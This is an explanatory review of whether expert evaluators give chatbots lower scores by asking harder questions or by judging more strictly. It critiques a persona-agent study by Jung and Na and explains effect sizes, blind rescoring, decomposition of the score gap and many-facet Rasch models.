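# Expert evaluators as probes of language models: does expertise lower scores by exposing harder failures?

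## The claim and the ideas it depends on

A conversational AI system is a program, such as ChatGPT or a shop's customer-service assistant, that answers people in ordinary language over several turns. Developers and researchers often judge such a system by asking people to try it and score it, and the score depends partly on who tries it. Suppose a network engineer and a first-year student each spend ten minutes with the same technical-support assistant and rate it from 0 to 1. The engineer gives it 0.6 and the student 0.8. What can we learn about the assistant from these scores?

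We can't yet conclude much from the engineer giving a lower score than the student, because two different explanations fit the scores. The engineer may have asked about a fault that had puzzled her for a week, while the student asked how to reset a password. Both scores could then be fair, and the lower one would reflect a weakness that the student's question didn't test. Or the two may have asked nearly the same question and got nearly the same answer, but the engineer noticed a wrong step that the student missed.

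Jung and Na (2026), in *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries*, had a language model play both the experts and the novices. They favour the explanation that experts score a system lower because they pose harder queries, which expose limits that don't show in simpler conversations. The *expertise effect* is the difference between the average scores that experts and novices give the same system, whatever its cause. The *probing effect* is the part that arises because experts hold different, harder conversations with the system. The *strictness effect* is the part that arises because experts give the same answer a lower score, whether because they have higher standards or because they notice more errors. In these terms, Jung and Na claim that the expertise effect comes from probing.

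### Who chooses the test

In *fixed-answer evaluation*, all evaluators score the same stored answers. For example, a researcher might collect a hundred replies from an assistant and show them all to ten experts and ten novices. A probing effect cannot occur in this design because no evaluator influences the replies, so if the experts give lower scores, the cause must be how they judge. In *interactive evaluation*, each evaluator holds their own conversation with the system and then scores it. The evaluator picks the question, decides how much background to supply and chooses whether to push after a weak reply, so each evaluator tests the system differently.

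The person using a model can change the outcome a great deal. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ on ten medical scenarios written for the study. Given the full text, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public who used the same models to work through the scenarios named one in fewer than 34.5%. This was partly because the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, and partly because people left correct suggestions out of their final answers. These models are old, and the gap may be a different size with newer ones.

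Other researchers have found a similar mismatch on less specialised tasks. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) turned 396 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, into 7,336 conversations between people and models. They found that a model's accuracy alone did not predict the accuracy of a person using it. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), the model that performed worst without users could match or beat the others when people worked with it. Neither study compares experts with novices, but they make the claim possible, since one system can perform very differently depending on what its users type.

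### When a language model plays the evaluator

Experts' time is expensive, so researchers often give the evaluator's work to a language model. An evaluator both asks questions and judges the answers, and a model can do either. A *model judge* receives an answer or a whole conversation, together with instructions about what counts as good, and returns a score. A *persona agent* is a language model instructed to act as a particular kind of user, such as an impatient hospital pharmacist with twenty years' experience. It sends messages to the system under test as a person would. The same persona agent may then score the conversation, in which case it does both the asking and the judging.

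Language models differ somewhat from people both as simulated users and as judges. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks, using the same assistant throughout. The simulated users were more polite, volunteered more details at the start and complained less when things went wrong. The assistant succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people, and did better with most of the general-purpose simulated users, succeeding on up to 77.8%. GPT-5.1, the model they examined most closely as a judge, rated the quality of the conversation more generously than people did but was slightly harsher about whether the assistant had completed the task, so it is too simple to correct model judges' scores for leniency alone.

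A model told to act as a novice still has its knowledge, and that knowledge can affect its answers. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, asked six models to take a reading test as a typical Norwegian pupil of ten or eleven would, and the prompt said that such a pupil may make mistakes. Real pupils answered about 69% of the questions correctly, while the models answered between 96% and 99% correctly. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, told persona agents that they had never heard of certain obscure products and organisations. When asked, the agents denied knowing them, but they rated the real items with a good record about 0.32 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than invented items with similar names.

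The word "expert" in an instruction also adds no knowledge. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), telling a model that it was an expert lowered its accuracy on MMLU in all four groups of subjects. The label may still change what a persona agent asks about, which could be enough to produce the probing effect. Testing whether its questions resemble a real expert's requires a comparison with people, and the early evidence is not encouraging. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated shoppers exposed different patterns of failure from those that human shoppers met.

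### Measuring the gap: Cohen's d

A gap of 0.05 between experts and novices means little until one knows how much scores vary anyway. Researchers therefore often report *Cohen's d*, the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{M_E - M_N}{s_p}, \qquad s_p = \sqrt{\frac{(n_E-1)s_E^2 + (n_N-1)s_N^2}{n_E+n_N-2}}$$

Here $M$ is a group's mean score, $s$ its standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of a score from the mean) and $n$ the number of scores, with $E$ for experts and $N$ for novices. Take fifty expert scores with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.22, and fifty novice scores with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.18. Because the groups are equal in size, the pooled variance is just the average of the two variances, (0.0484 + 0.0324) / 2 = 0.0404, and its square root is 0.201. So

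$$d = \frac{0.75 - 0.80}{0.201} \approx -0.25.$$

The minus sign means that the experts scored lower; some papers report only the size. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, a d of this size means that a randomly chosen novice score is higher than a randomly chosen expert score about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

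Because d is a ratio, it can grow in magnitude without the experts becoming harsher. If both standard deviations in the example were 0.05, the same gap of 0.05 would give a d of −1. A larger d in one study than in another may therefore only mean that the evaluators within each group agreed more closely. Nor does d show why the means differ, so a probing effect and a strictness effect of equal size would produce the same d.

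### What makes an evaluator an expert

Researchers use "expert" to mean several things that can occur separately. The most obvious is domain knowledge. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) describe an answer about testing a microphone array. A scientist from the field noticed an error in the sequence of tests, while the developer of the question-answering system, who knew a good deal about language models, noted only that the answer lacked detail and crucial information.

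Skill at testing is a separate kind of expertise. Nielsen (1992), in *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, studied people who inspect an interface against a list of design principles. Usability specialists did this better than non-specialists, and "double experts", who also knew the kind of interface in question, did better still. Itkonen, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2013), in *The Role of the Tester's Knowledge in Exploratory Software Testing*, filmed 12 sessions at four organisations while testers thought aloud. The testers used their knowledge both to choose what to try and to recognise wrong results. In chatbot evaluation, the first use contributes to the probing effect and the second to the strictness effect. The two effects are hard to separate, in large part because the same person uses their knowledge in both ways at once.

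Experience with chatbots is a different kind of expertise from knowledge of a subject, and in one study it went with better outcomes. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the chatbot Claude, compared users who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer ones. The longer-standing users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often, and the gap was about 3 points within the same narrow task. The comparison is limited because Claude judged which conversations succeeded, and because people who found the product useless had presumably left before six months were up.

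Many studies measure expertise by asking people how expert they are. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, pooled three correlations between people's ratings of their own AI literacy and their scores on a test of it, and got 0.055, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. All three come from a single research programme and concern knowledge of AI. People can probably report their profession, such as cardiology, more accurately. But when they rate their expertise on a sliding scale from novice upwards, the rating may be a poor measure of it.

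The label on a persona agent is even weaker, because it is only a line in a prompt. A similar label is one that a model infers from a person's writing. In *Speaking the Right Language* (2025), GPT-4-Turbo read the user's side of about 25,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot and rated each user on a five-step scale from novice to expert. Labels inferred from writing can be badly wrong. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), novices who took an exam with an AI assistant often pasted in the exam questions word for word, against instructions. This made their queries longer and more full of jargon, so they looked more expert than the actual experts' queries.

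The claim about probing makes most sense for domain knowledge, because a person usually has to know a field to know which of its questions are hard. Evidence about the other kinds of expertise is only indirectly relevant to the claim.

### Hard questions and deliberate attacks

The claim mainly concerns the hard questions that ordinarily come up when experts use a system for their own work. Experts may also be good at *red teaming*, in which safety teams deliberately try to make a system fail, for instance by talking a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions. Jung and Na call their expert agents "adversarial probes" but describe their setting as broader than safety red teaming.

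Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, give a good picture of such questions. Physicians at an Israeli hospital put dilemmas about their own patients to three models, choosing cases that they could not settle without going to the medical literature. They rated about 57% of the cases as moderately complex and 25% as complex. Nobody was trying to break anything. (The study had no novices, so it cannot show an expertise effect.)

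The line between using a system and testing it is not sharp. The scientists who worked with Martin-Boyle and colleagues questioned a system about papers they had written themselves, so they already knew the answers and were plainly testing it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues place this in the "Manchester" tradition of evaluation, which probes what a system can do, rather than the "Cranfield" tradition, which measures whether it meets a user's need. Laypeople test too: one participant in the study by Bean and colleagues seems to have held back a symptom to check the model's suggestions against it. If an expert scored a system low after asking what experts ask at work, other experts can expect similar trouble, but a low score after a determined attack is a much poorer guide to how the system will perform in their work.

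### Four premises and three rivals

Spelled out, the argument needs four things to be true.

1. Experts ask harder questions than novices do.
2. Systems do worse on those questions.
3. This difference, and not stricter judging, explains the lower scores.
4. The failures that experts find include kinds that novices do not reach.

The opening premise uses "harder" in its everyday sense, to mean more specialised, more detailed and with more conditions to satisfy. Such a question isn't necessarily hard for the system. *Query difficulty* is how likely a system is to fail on a request under a fixed standard of judging, and it has to rise for systems to do worse. A question with many technical terms might even have a lower query difficulty than a vague one, because the terms specify exactly what the model should look for.

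The premise about kinds of failure is somewhat independent of the others. A *failure category* is a group of observed failures treated as one kind, such as ignoring a detail that the user supplied. *Coverage* is the share of a system's failure categories that a set of evaluators has found. Experts could have wider coverage than novices and still give the same average score, if the extra failures were rare. They could also give lower scores because they met the same kinds of failure as novices, but more often.

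Three other effects could explain the evidence for the argument or make it harder to interpret. Experts may hold the same conversations as novices but score the answers lower, which is the strictness effect. Knowledgeable users may also state their requests more precisely and so get better answers. This *clarity effect* raises experts' scores and can hide a real probing effect. Finally, if experts hold more or longer conversations than novices, they will tend to find more kinds of failure even if they are no better at finding them in a given amount of time.

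## The study that proposed experts as adversarial probes

Jung and Na published their study in April 2026 and later revised it. They mainly wanted to know how many evaluators it takes to assess a chatbot. They found that a panel's average score stabilizes quickly as the panel grows, while new failures keep appearing for longer. Their claim about experts is part of their explanation for why new failures keep appearing.

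### How the agents talked and scored

Jung and Na wrote 32 personas for their agents: 8 experts, 17 intermediates and 7 novices. Each persona has an occupation, an age, a region and a number between 0 and 1 for each of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). One expert is the 46-year-old chief technology officer of a very large company, with an agreeableness of 0.38, and one novice is a 21-year-old college freshman with an agreeableness of 0.62.

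Every agent worked through the same 15 tasks, which covered five domains (business software, programming, online shopping, education and health) at three levels of complexity, with a limit of 4, 10 or 20 turns. Jung and Na ran the full set of 480 conversations twice, with different models. In the first run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the evaluators and GPT-5.4 was the system under test. In the second, GLM-5 played the evaluators and DeepSeek V3.2 was the system under test. The 960 sessions cost $229 in total.

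In each turn of a session, the agent sends a message, reads the reply, and writes a diary entry that the system under test never sees. The entry contains a score for the reply between 0 and 1, a reason for that score from the persona's point of view, and any problems or strengths. The agent also updates an "emotional state" with five parts: trust, frustration, engagement, patience and fatigue. Its personality traits determine how strongly a good or bad reply changes each part. The diary and emotional state go into the agent's prompt before it writes its next message, so a poor early reply can affect what the agent asks later and how it judges the answers.

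How a session gets its final score is less clear. In the main text, the agent scores each reply in its diary, and Jung and Na call the averages "real-time (turn-by-turn)" scores. In an appendix, they describe a separate group of models, the "scoring ensemble", which produces each session's quality score and list of issues. If the diary sets the final score, a strict persona lowers it directly, but if the ensemble sets it, the persona's strictness can affect it only through what the ensemble reads, such as the agent's complaints to the system.

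### A small gap in scores

Experts gave lower scores than novices with both pairs of models. Cohen's d was 0.24 for the first pair and 0.17 for the second (Jung and Na give only the size here), and the experts' average was lower in 10 or 11 of the 15 tasks. The mean score was 0.807 for experts, 0.832 for intermediates and 0.837 for novices. The gap between experts and novices is about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most of it is between experts and intermediates.

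This evidence is weak. Each d compares 120 expert sessions with 105 novice sessions, so its confidence interval is wide. A lower average in 10 or 11 of 15 tasks is not very surprising either, since a fair coin lands heads at least 10 times in 15 about 15% of the time, and at least 11 times about 6% of the time. Jung and Na also broke down the variation in scores by source. Task complexity explained 4% to 8% of it and domain about 4%, while the evaluator's expertise explained less than 1% and was not statistically significant. They credit their personas with controlling the influence of expertise, but the result would look the same if expertise simply had a small effect.

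Individual agents' scores were also very noisy. When all 32 agents repeated one of the tasks, their first and second scores were almost unrelated (correlation 0.003). A lasting difference between evaluators, in knowledge or temperament, should make the same agents score low both times. The estimate is rough because it comes from 32 agents and one task, and an effect as small as d = 0.24 would hardly show up in it. Still, we can learn almost nothing from a single expert agent's low score.

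### What the blind judge could still see

These scores cannot separate probing from strictness, because the agents who held the conversations also judged them. Jung and Na therefore used *blind rescoring*, in which GLM-5 scored all 960 transcripts again without seeing the persona, the level of expertise or the original score. Expert-led conversations still scored lower, with a mean of 0.909 against 0.934 for novice-led ones (d = 0.19). Jung and Na conclude that the conversations themselves differed, and that harsher scoring by experts does not fully explain the gap.

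This is the best evidence for a probing effect in the study. If the experts had held the same conversations as the novices and merely marked them down, a single judge with a single standard should have found no gap. In fact the gap only shrank from 0.030 to 0.025. (It would be a mistake to read this as five parts probing to one part strictness, since GLM-5 scored everything about 0.10 higher than the agents had and may have used the scale differently.)

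The blind judge read the user's messages as well as the system's, so the expert's strictness could have lowered the blind score through the transcript. Suppose two agents receive the same adequate answer. The novice thanks the system, and the expert says the advice is generic and no help. A judge who knows nothing about either agent may well give the second conversation a lower score, because an unhappy user looks like a sign that something went wrong. The agents did express feelings in their messages. In a sample conversation that Jung and Na print, the expert's opening message describes the fault as "driving me absolutely crazy".

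GLM-5 had also played the evaluators in the second pair, so in half of the transcripts it was reading user messages it had written itself. Nothing suggests that this biased the comparison between experts and novices, but a model with no other role in the experiment would have been a better choice.

### The ablations

An *ablation* is an experiment that removes or weakens one part of a system to find out what that part does. Jung and Na ran two sets of ablations on one simple, one medium and one complex task. In the first set, they replaced the full "structured" persona, with its traits, emotional state and diary, with a simple persona prompt or no persona at all. In the second set, they kept the structured persona but used weaker models, either Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Sonnet 4.6 as the persona agent or three smaller models instead of the usual scoring ensemble.

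| Condition | Sessions | Spread of scores (SD) | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured persona | 24 | 0.087 | −0.35 |
| Simple persona | 24 | 0.160 | −0.17 |
| No persona | 24 | 0.164 | −1.03 |
| Weaker model as persona agent | 96 | 0.072 | −0.02 |
| Weaker models as scorers | 96 | 0.058 | −0.30 |

Jung and Na infer from the first set that structured personas moderate the expertise effect, which "explodes" without them. They infer from the second set that the probing comes from the persona agent, because the gap between experts and novices disappeared when they weakened that agent but remained when they weakened the scorers.

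The figure for agents without a persona does not fit well with the idea that experts score lower because a rich, realistic persona leads them to probe more deeply. If removing the persona removed all information about an agent's expertise, then the "experts" and "novices" in this condition were identical, and any difference between them was due to chance. If some mention of expertise remained in the prompt, then that label alone produced an effect about three times as large as the full persona did.

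The samples are also too small to provide strong evidence. Even if the 24 sessions in a condition had been split equally between experts and novices, the standard error of d would be about 0.4, which is larger than both −0.35 and −0.17 in magnitude. Multiplying each d by the spread in the table gives nearly the same rough gap for structured personas (0.030) and simple ones (0.027), so the doubling of d mostly reflects steadier scores rather than harsher experts.

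A fourth condition, in which one agent did each task eight times, also suggests noise. Its scores had a spread of 0.151, well above the 0.087 for eight different agents with structured personas, even though different agents would be expected to vary at least as much as a single agent repeating the task. Perhaps the repeated agent happened to be erratic.

The change in d from −0.35 with strong persona agents to −0.02 with weak ones is well within what chance could produce. The comparison involved all 32 agents, but the baseline of −0.35 comes from the smaller ablation, which had only eight agents per task. Even if the change is real, it could have two explanations, because the persona agent both holds the conversation and writes the diary. A weaker model might ask easier questions, which would remove a probing effect, or notice fewer mistakes in the answers, which would remove a strictness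 effect. Either would bring d close to zero. Telling them apart would require having the weak model hold the conversation and the strong one write the diary, and then the reverse.

Changing the model that plays the user can also alter results for reasons unrelated to expertise. Seshadri and colleagues found that an assistant's success rate on shopping tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. A stronger model also may not play an expert more faithfully. Zhou and colleagues compared simulated users with people and found that greater general ability did not reliably make a model behave more like a real user.

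### What the personas are needed for

Jung and Na changed their explanation of why personas matter between the first version of the paper and the revision. In the first version, they argued from the small ablation that their two main findings, the quickly settling scores and the slower discovery of failures, required structured personas. For the revision, they ran a much larger control in which 32 identical agents with no persona did all 15 tasks, adding 480 sessions.

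The identical agents gave almost the same results as agents with different personas. The reliability of a panel's average score was 0.931 for 32 identical agents and 0.929 for 32 agents with different personas, where 1 means that another such panel would reproduce the scores perfectly. For panels of four, the figures were 0.593 and 0.621. The curve of discoveries also had nearly the same shape. The revised abstract therefore describes both patterns as general features of holding many sessions with a system whose answers vary. It attributes more modest benefits to structured personas: steadier scores and 47% more observations per session than a simple persona prompt produces.

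This also weakens the case for experts. Expert probing was supposed to help explain why large panels keep finding new problems. If 32 copies of one agent keep finding new problems at about the same rate, experts aren't needed to explain the pattern. Experts might still find different problems from the copies, but the shape of the curve isn't evidence that they do. The revised abstract still describes expert judges as probes that push discovery towards the rarest failures.

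### Experts outside their field

The eight experts are an IT project manager, a systems architect, an AI researcher, a physicist, a startup founder, a medical educator, a CTO and a technology vice-president. Only the medical educator has an obvious connection to health or education. Jung and Na class a 62-year-old retired nurse as a novice and a 43-year-old teacher as an intermediate. Each agent did every task and kept the same label throughout, so the CTO counted as an expert on the health tasks and the nurse as a novice. The labels seem to reflect familiarity with technology, or perhaps professional standing, more than knowledge of the task's subject.

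Six of the 15 tasks concern business software or programming, which most of these experts might know well. Scores were lower with experts in at least ten tasks, so at least four of those were about shopping, education or health. Domain knowledge can't easily explain the lower scores there. A model playing a CTO still has medical knowledge, though, and the word "expert" may lead it to ask more demanding questions on any subject. That would still be a probing effect, but we would learn little from it about what happens when a real cardiologist tests a chatbot on cardiology.

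The mismatch could also hide a larger effect. If only the experts who knew their subject probed hard, averaging them with the others would shrink the gap. Researchers could test this without new conversations by relabeling the agents for each domain, so that the nurse counts as an expert on health, and recalculating the gap.

The design may also understate probing because Jung and Na gave experts and novices the same tasks. The experts could make these tasks harder only by adding details and asking follow-up questions, whereas in ordinary use they also choose what to ask about.

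### Expertise mixed with temperament

The experts also have different personalities from the novices. Averaging the traits in Jung and Na's list of personas gives an agreeableness of 0.42 for the experts and 0.59 for the novices. Every expert except the medical educator is at 0.42 or below, and every novice is at 0.44 or above. The experts also average higher on conscientiousness (0.63 against 0.50) and openness (0.67 against 0.48).

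When Jung and Na checked whether the personalities had any effect, they found that more agreeable agents gained more trust in the system over a conversation, with a correlation of 0.75. They count this strong correlation as a success, but it also means that the experts were, on the whole, built to be slow to trust. They also say that a persona determines "how strictly" an agent evaluates as well as how it interacts. Some or all of the lower scores might therefore come from temperament.

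There is separate evidence that a disagreeable persona can change a model's judgement without any difference in expertise. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, had five models grade how relevant the same documents were to search queries, first with no assigned personality and then with a high or low level of each Big Five trait. With low agreeableness, every model's grades matched those of human graders more closely than with no personality. Chen and colleagues suggest that models are normally too ready to approve and that a disagreeable persona makes them stricter, though they leave the exact mechanism open. Cheng, Hui and Cascio (2017), in *Leniency Bias in Performance Ratings*, found a similar pattern among staff at a Hong Kong estate agency who rated one another's work. Those who were more agreeable or extraverted tended to be more lenient.

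A persona agent can also keep complaining even when the answers are good. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users to see whether existing checks would catch them. One fault turned a real user's annoyance with a particular assistant into a permanent trait, so the simulated user stayed critical even when another assistant did everything it was asked. Three sets of checks from earlier work each caught only five or six of the ten faults. A simulated expert could therefore behave plausibly in most respects and still give low scores that the answers don't deserve.

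Two results count somewhat against temperament as the whole explanation. First, the intermediate agents' average agreeableness is 0.51, about halfway between the experts' and the novices'. If agreeableness alone set the scores, the intermediates' mean score should also be about halfway, near 0.822, but it was 0.832, much closer to the novices'. Second, scores given during the conversations were lower than the blind scores for everyone, which Jung and Na attribute to feelings that build up over a conversation. If the experts' cooler temperament had strongly affected their scoring, this drop should have been much larger for them than for the novices, but the drops were almost equal, at 0.102 and 0.097. Both results depend on differences of about 0.01 or less in noisy data, and the second can't rule out complaints that lowered both kinds of score.

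The 17 intermediates allow a better test because they share an expertise label but differ in agreeableness. Eight are at 0.42 or below, and the other nine are at 0.56 or above. If the less agreeable group scored the systems about 0.03 lower than the more agreeable group, temperament would be enough to account for the gap between experts and novices. This objection would be much weaker if the two groups gave the same scores.

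### Two examples that point away from probing

Jung and Na introduce the diary with an example that illustrates strictness better than probing. The CTO and a student receive the same reply to an account access problem, a generic list of steps such as clearing the browser's cache. The CTO gives it 0.4 and the student gives it 0.8. The CTO complains that the reply doesn't address the error code he supplied or offer a diagnosis based on the access rights attached to each user's role. The code was 403, which means that the server understood the request but refused it. The student finds the instructions clear and only wishes the reply explained why the problem occurs.

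Since the reply is the same, the difference of 0.4 comes at least partly from how the two agents judge it. The CTO's complaint about access rights looks like pure strictness, because he expects a kind of diagnosis that wouldn't occur to the student. His complaint about the error code mixes strictness with a small probing effect, because the reply ignored a detail he had given and was therefore a worse answer to his message than to a vaguer one. To isolate strictness, both the question and the answer must be identical.

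The other example, printed in an appendix, pairs an expert and a novice on the same programming task, which involves intermittent service timeouts. In the first message, the expert names the two services involved, reports that the timeouts cluster every six or seven hours, and gives connection pool statistics. The novice mentions only intermittent timeouts and asks for help. Jung and Na comment that the expert's details force the system either to give precise advice or to fail. It evidently did not fail, since the expert's session scored 0.94 after 5 turns, while the novice's scored 0.91 after 17.

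In the paper's example of how expertise shapes a conversation, the expert's conversation scored higher, which is the opposite of what the probing claim predicts. The clarity effect explains this more naturally, since the expert gave the system the information it needed and it solved the problem in less than a third as many turns. However, both scores are high, and one pair of conversations can't overturn an average.

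### The missing comparison with human experts

Jung and Na did collect scores from people, to check that the persona agents' scores were realistic. They recruited 50 participants through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. After they removed incomplete and duplicate submissions, 43 people and 86 sessions with GPT-5.4 remained. A person's score and an agent's score for the same task differed by 0.188 on average, while two people's scores differed by 0.201. A formal test supported the conclusion that these two averages are within 0.05 of each other.

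So the agents disagreed with people about as much as people disagreed with one another. This doesn't validate the expertise effect, because the comparison pools experts, intermediates and novices, and its margin of 0.05 is wider than the gap of 0.03 between the expert and novice agents. The agents could pass this test even if human experts' scores were no lower than novices'.

The two kinds of evaluator also wrote differently. People's messages averaged 98 characters, while the agents' averaged between 214 and 293, depending on the condition. Longer messages leave more room for details, which can make a request harder to satisfy or easier to answer. Simulation may also distort the results most where the probing claim needs them to be accurate. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users made an assistant look worse than it did with people on challenging tasks, and better on moderately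 difficult ones. If the same held here, simulated experts with hard questions would exaggerate the probing effect.

Six of the 43 participants rated themselves as experts, 14 as intermediates and 23 as novices. Jung and Na report no comparison between the experts' scores and the novices', although it would have been the study's only direct evidence about human experts. Each participant did two tasks, so the comparison would have included at most 12 expert sessions, too few to detect a gap as small as the one between the agents.

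## How to separate harder questions from stricter judging

In an ordinary interactive evaluation, the same person holds the conversation and scores it. To find out whether a low score comes from the questions or from the judging, researchers have to separate these two jobs. Let m(asker, judge) be the average score when the first group holds the conversations and the second group scores them, with E for experts and N for novices. This gives four averages, shown here with invented numbers:

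| | Novices judge | Experts judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Novices ask** | m(N,N) = 0.84 | m(N,E) = 0.80 |
| **Experts ask** | m(E,N) = 0.82 | m(E,E) = 0.74 |

If evaluators score only their own conversations, a study yields just m(N,N) and m(E,E). The expertise effect is the gap between them, 0.84 − 0.74 = 0.10. The other two averages require novices to score experts' conversations and experts to score novices' conversations.

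With all four averages, we can get from 0.84 to 0.74 in two steps. If we change the conversations first and the judges second, the gap splits like this:

$$m(N,N)-m(E,E)=\underbrace{[m(N,N)-m(E,N)]}_{\text{probing: } 0.02}+\underbrace{[m(E,N)-m(E,E)]}_{\text{strictness: } 0.08}$$

If we change the judges first, we get a different split:

$$m(N,N)-m(E,E)=\underbrace{[m(N,N)-m(N,E)]}_{\text{strictness: } 0.04}+\underbrace{[m(N,E)-m(E,E)]}_{\text{probing: } 0.06}$$

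Probing accounts for 0.02 of the gap with novice judges and 0.06 with expert judges because novices overlook failures in hard conversations. Suppose the experts' questions bring out extra failures that lower the score by 0.06 when an expert judges them. A novice judge who notices only a third of those failures lowers it by 0.02. The effect of stricter judging also doubles, from 0.04 to 0.08, because hard conversations contain more failures that only an expert would notice.

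### Why the split has no single answer

The two splits would agree if the judge's expertise changed every conversation's score by the same amount. For example, if novices had scored the experts' conversations at 0.78, probing would be 0.06 and strictness 0.04 in either order. In the original example, probing and strictness *interact*, meaning the size of each depends on the other. The interaction is 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04, and this part of the gap appears only when an expert both asks and judges.

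Demographers face the same problem when they compare death rates. In 1955, Evelyn Kitagawa asked how much of the difference between two populations' death rates came from their different mixes of ages, and how much from different death rates at the same age. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) describes her two methods. The first averages over the two populations, which in our example gives 0.04 for probing and 0.06 for strictness. The second reports the interaction separately, and gives 0.02 for probing, 0.04 for strictness and 0.04 for the interaction. The first method is convenient, but its equal split of the interaction between probing and strictness is only a convention.

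Reporting the interaction is more informative. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, make a similar case in medicine, where researchers often treat such interactions as a nuisance. In chatbot evaluation, the interaction measures failures that experts bring out and novices don't notice. A developer that had novices check a sample of experts' conversations would miss most of these failures.

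If a study can report only one figure for probing, the one from expert judges (0.06) seems best for assessing the system, provided that experts take off marks for real errors. If they are merely harder to please, this larger figure partly reflects their taste. The four averages aren't enough to tell which is true.

The expertise effect alone doesn't show whether differences in question difficulty and judging strictness each raise or lower experts' scores. Von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf (2021), in *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates*, compared early figures from China and Italy. The fatality rate among confirmed cases was lower in Italy in every age group, but higher overall because Italy's confirmed cases were much older. Similarly, experts could judge every conversation more leniently than novices would and still give lower scores on average, if their own conversations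 were much harder.

### The Rasch model and why it needs overlap

Exam boards have a version of this problem whenever different examiners mark different students. Many of them use the *many-facet Rasch model*, which estimates how able the students are, how hard the tasks are and how severe the examiners are, all on one scale. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply it to language models that rate hateful comments. Adapted to a chatbot, the model is

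$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}}=\theta-\delta-\alpha-\tau_k.$$

Here $P_k$ is the probability that a judge gives rating $k$, and $P_{k-1}$ is the probability of the rating just below it. The system's ability is $\theta$, the conversation's difficulty is $\delta$, and the judge's severity is $\alpha$. The threshold $\tau_k$ allows some steps on the rating scale to be harder than others. Greater ability makes the higher rating more likely, while a harder conversation or a more severe judge makes that rating less likely.

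With only two ratings, pass and fail, we can leave out the threshold. Suppose the system's ability is 2, an expert's conversations have a difficulty of 0.5, and the expert's severity is also 0.5. Then the log-odds of a pass are 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, which is a probability of 73%. We get the same probability with a difficulty of 1 and a severity of 0, or a difficulty of 0 and a severity of 1. If this expert scores only their own conversations, we can raise the difficulty by any amount and lower the severity by the same amount without changing any prediction, so collecting more of these conversations wouldn't help us separate the two.

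Having one other person judge the expert's conversations would help a great deal in separating harder questions from stricter judging. A novice whose severity is known to be 0 should pass 73% of the conversations if their difficulty is 1, and 82% if it is 0.5.

Statisticians call a design *nested* when each conversation has only its own judge, and *crossed* when every judge scores every conversation. John Michael Linacre, who extended the Rasch model to judges, describes the problem with nested designs in *Subset connectedness*, a help page for his Winsteps software. When groups of ratings have nothing in common, infinitely many sets of estimates fit the data equally well, and the program prints one of them with a warning. Comparisons within a group are still valid. For example, if the same experts put the same questions to two chatbots, their severity affects both scores, so we can still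 rank the chatbots.

A study can look crossed when it is nested. In Jung and Na's study, all 32 agents did all 15 tasks, so a Rasch program would find plenty of overlap and report a severity for each agent. But the agents shared only the tasks, and each held its own conversation about them. If an expert agent made a task harder by adding conditions, the program would count that extra difficulty as severity, and the result would look like a strictness effect even if probing had caused all of it.

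The standard model also has no term for an interaction. In the invented example, the interaction remains when the four averages are expressed as log-odds, with a probing effect of 0.14 for novice judges and 0.34 for expert judges. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of common Rasch models, which usually assume that a judge is equally severe towards everything they rate. In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute show how to add the missing term. Their regression estimates how strict each grader is, how hard each question is, and whether particular graders are unusually harsh on particular questions. They demonstrate it on simulated data in which every grader scores the same answers, so it still requires overlap.

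### What recent studies of severity have found

Several recent studies have applied these methods to the people and language models that score AI systems or written work. They matter here because a judge's severity can be larger than the effect the judge is supposed to measure.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, reanalysed 6,312 ratings that 15 trained people had given to summaries of news articles, most of them written by language models. Some raters were consistently harsher than others, and adjusting for this changed the ranking of the 19 sources of summaries. Some of the change had another cause, because the ranking had already shifted in a simpler statistical model with no term for raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also tried adding the summary's source as a separate term, but couldn't estimate that version from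 the data. Even ratings with some overlap may not support every comparison that researchers want to make.

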